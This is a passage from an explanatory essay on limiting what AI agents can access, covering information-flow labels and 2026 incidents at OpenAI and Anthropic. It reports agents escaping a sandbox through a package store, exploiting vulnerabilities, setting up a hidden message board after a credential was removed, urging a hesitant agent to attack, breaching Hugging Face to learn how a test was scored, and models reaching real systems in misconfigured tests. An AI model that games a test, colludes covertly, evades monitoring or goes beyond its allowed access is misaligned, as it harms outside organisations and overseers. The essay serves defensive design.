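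Fides tracks labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness throughout the agent's work. Trusted code around each tool attaches these labels to the tool's results, so the protection depends on that code labelling the data correctly.

This protection can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL stopped every attack in *SecureClaw*'s test but finished only about half as many ordinary tasks as Progent. Part of the reason may be that many tasks can't be fully planned in advance. An agent often learns what to do next from something it has just read, and keeping that text from the planner limits the agent's ability to adapt.

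Labels can also block legitimate work. It is hard to tell which parts of the input a language model used, so a cautious system has to assume that the model's output depends on everything it has read. If the invoice agent reads all 46 invoices in one session, its output could reveal any supplier's prices, so the system wouldn't let it email any of the 19 suppliers. The company could avoid this by processing each supplier's invoices in a separate session, but that would take more work to set up.

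The company could also allow exceptions through declassification, which releases restricted data when a policy authorises it, and endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. If the clerk had to approve every exception, she might do so as automatically as she approves other prompts. Prudentia, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, gives the planner the policies and labels in advance so that it can choose plans that need fewer approvals.

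Rajani and colleagues support this approach with a proof that tracking where values come from prevents confused deputy attacks in their programming language, with fewer restrictions than capabilities need. But their programs consist of ordinary statements, and tracing a value through those is much easier than tracing it through a language model.

Untrusted text can cause harm even when its length or format is limited. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which an agent asks a source whether a draft is approved for release, and the source may answer only yes or no. A one-word answer leaves little room for a planted instruction, but a "yes" could still lead the agent to send confidential data outside the company. The system therefore has to check whether the source has the authority to approve the release.

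### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented breaches of 2026 happened during tests of how well models could hack, and at least one company had switched off some of its usual safeguards. The tests are useful mainly as evidence of how particular limits failed, since they didn't compare one access control with another.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking such a test. OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet, but they could install software from an internal package store that could itself contact the internet. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that blocking direct access was insufficient, because agents could reach and exploit shared services that had their own routes out. Agents also exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to reach the internet, so this part of the incident went well beyond misusing permitted access.

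The failure of the limit on communication between agents was closer to Hardy's story. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but it had given them a shared credential for the package store. In May, agents in earlier training runs used the credential to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any vulnerability. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in early July, but agents soon set up another message board.

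*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the new board required only the minimal permissions for installing packages. The store was not designed to keep its users from communicating. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the policy allowed agents to install packages, but one effect of that permission was that agents could pass notes. A narrower role might not have helped, because the permission was already about as small as the job allowed. Giving each agent its own store probably would have helped.

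Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free. They had to rely heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their counts are probably more reliable than their explanations of the agents' behavior.

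Nobody had planted a hostile instruction. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents kept looking for ways to pass, and Wijk and colleagues judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A message from another agent doesn't authorise anything, but OpenAI says its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received in such messages. A company whose agents pass work to each other through tickets should expect the same weakness.

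Monitoring produced warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on in time, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after the main attack on Hugging Face.

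OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its monitors with hindsight, and the problem in June wasn't a missing alert.

The agents also lacked the protections in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments, using the product version's software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. A company's invoice agent is therefore probably much less likely to behave this way. But instructions don't limit what happens when an agent does try an attack. OpenAI has since restricted indirect routes to the internet as well as direct ones, with separate layers of control so that one failure doesn't give an agent internet access.

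### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The runs were hacking exercises, so this rate can't be used to estimate the risk from an agent doing office work.

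The intended limit was the same as OpenAI's, but it failed for a simpler reason. The models' instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but the third-party test environments were misconfigured and had internet access. A model relying on those instructions could have treated a real company's system as part of the exercise.

The network path was open in these incidents, so they are weak evidence against closing network paths. They show why a company should test from the agent's own machine that blocked connections fail, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the environment. Anthropic found its three incidents only after another company's breach prompted it to look.
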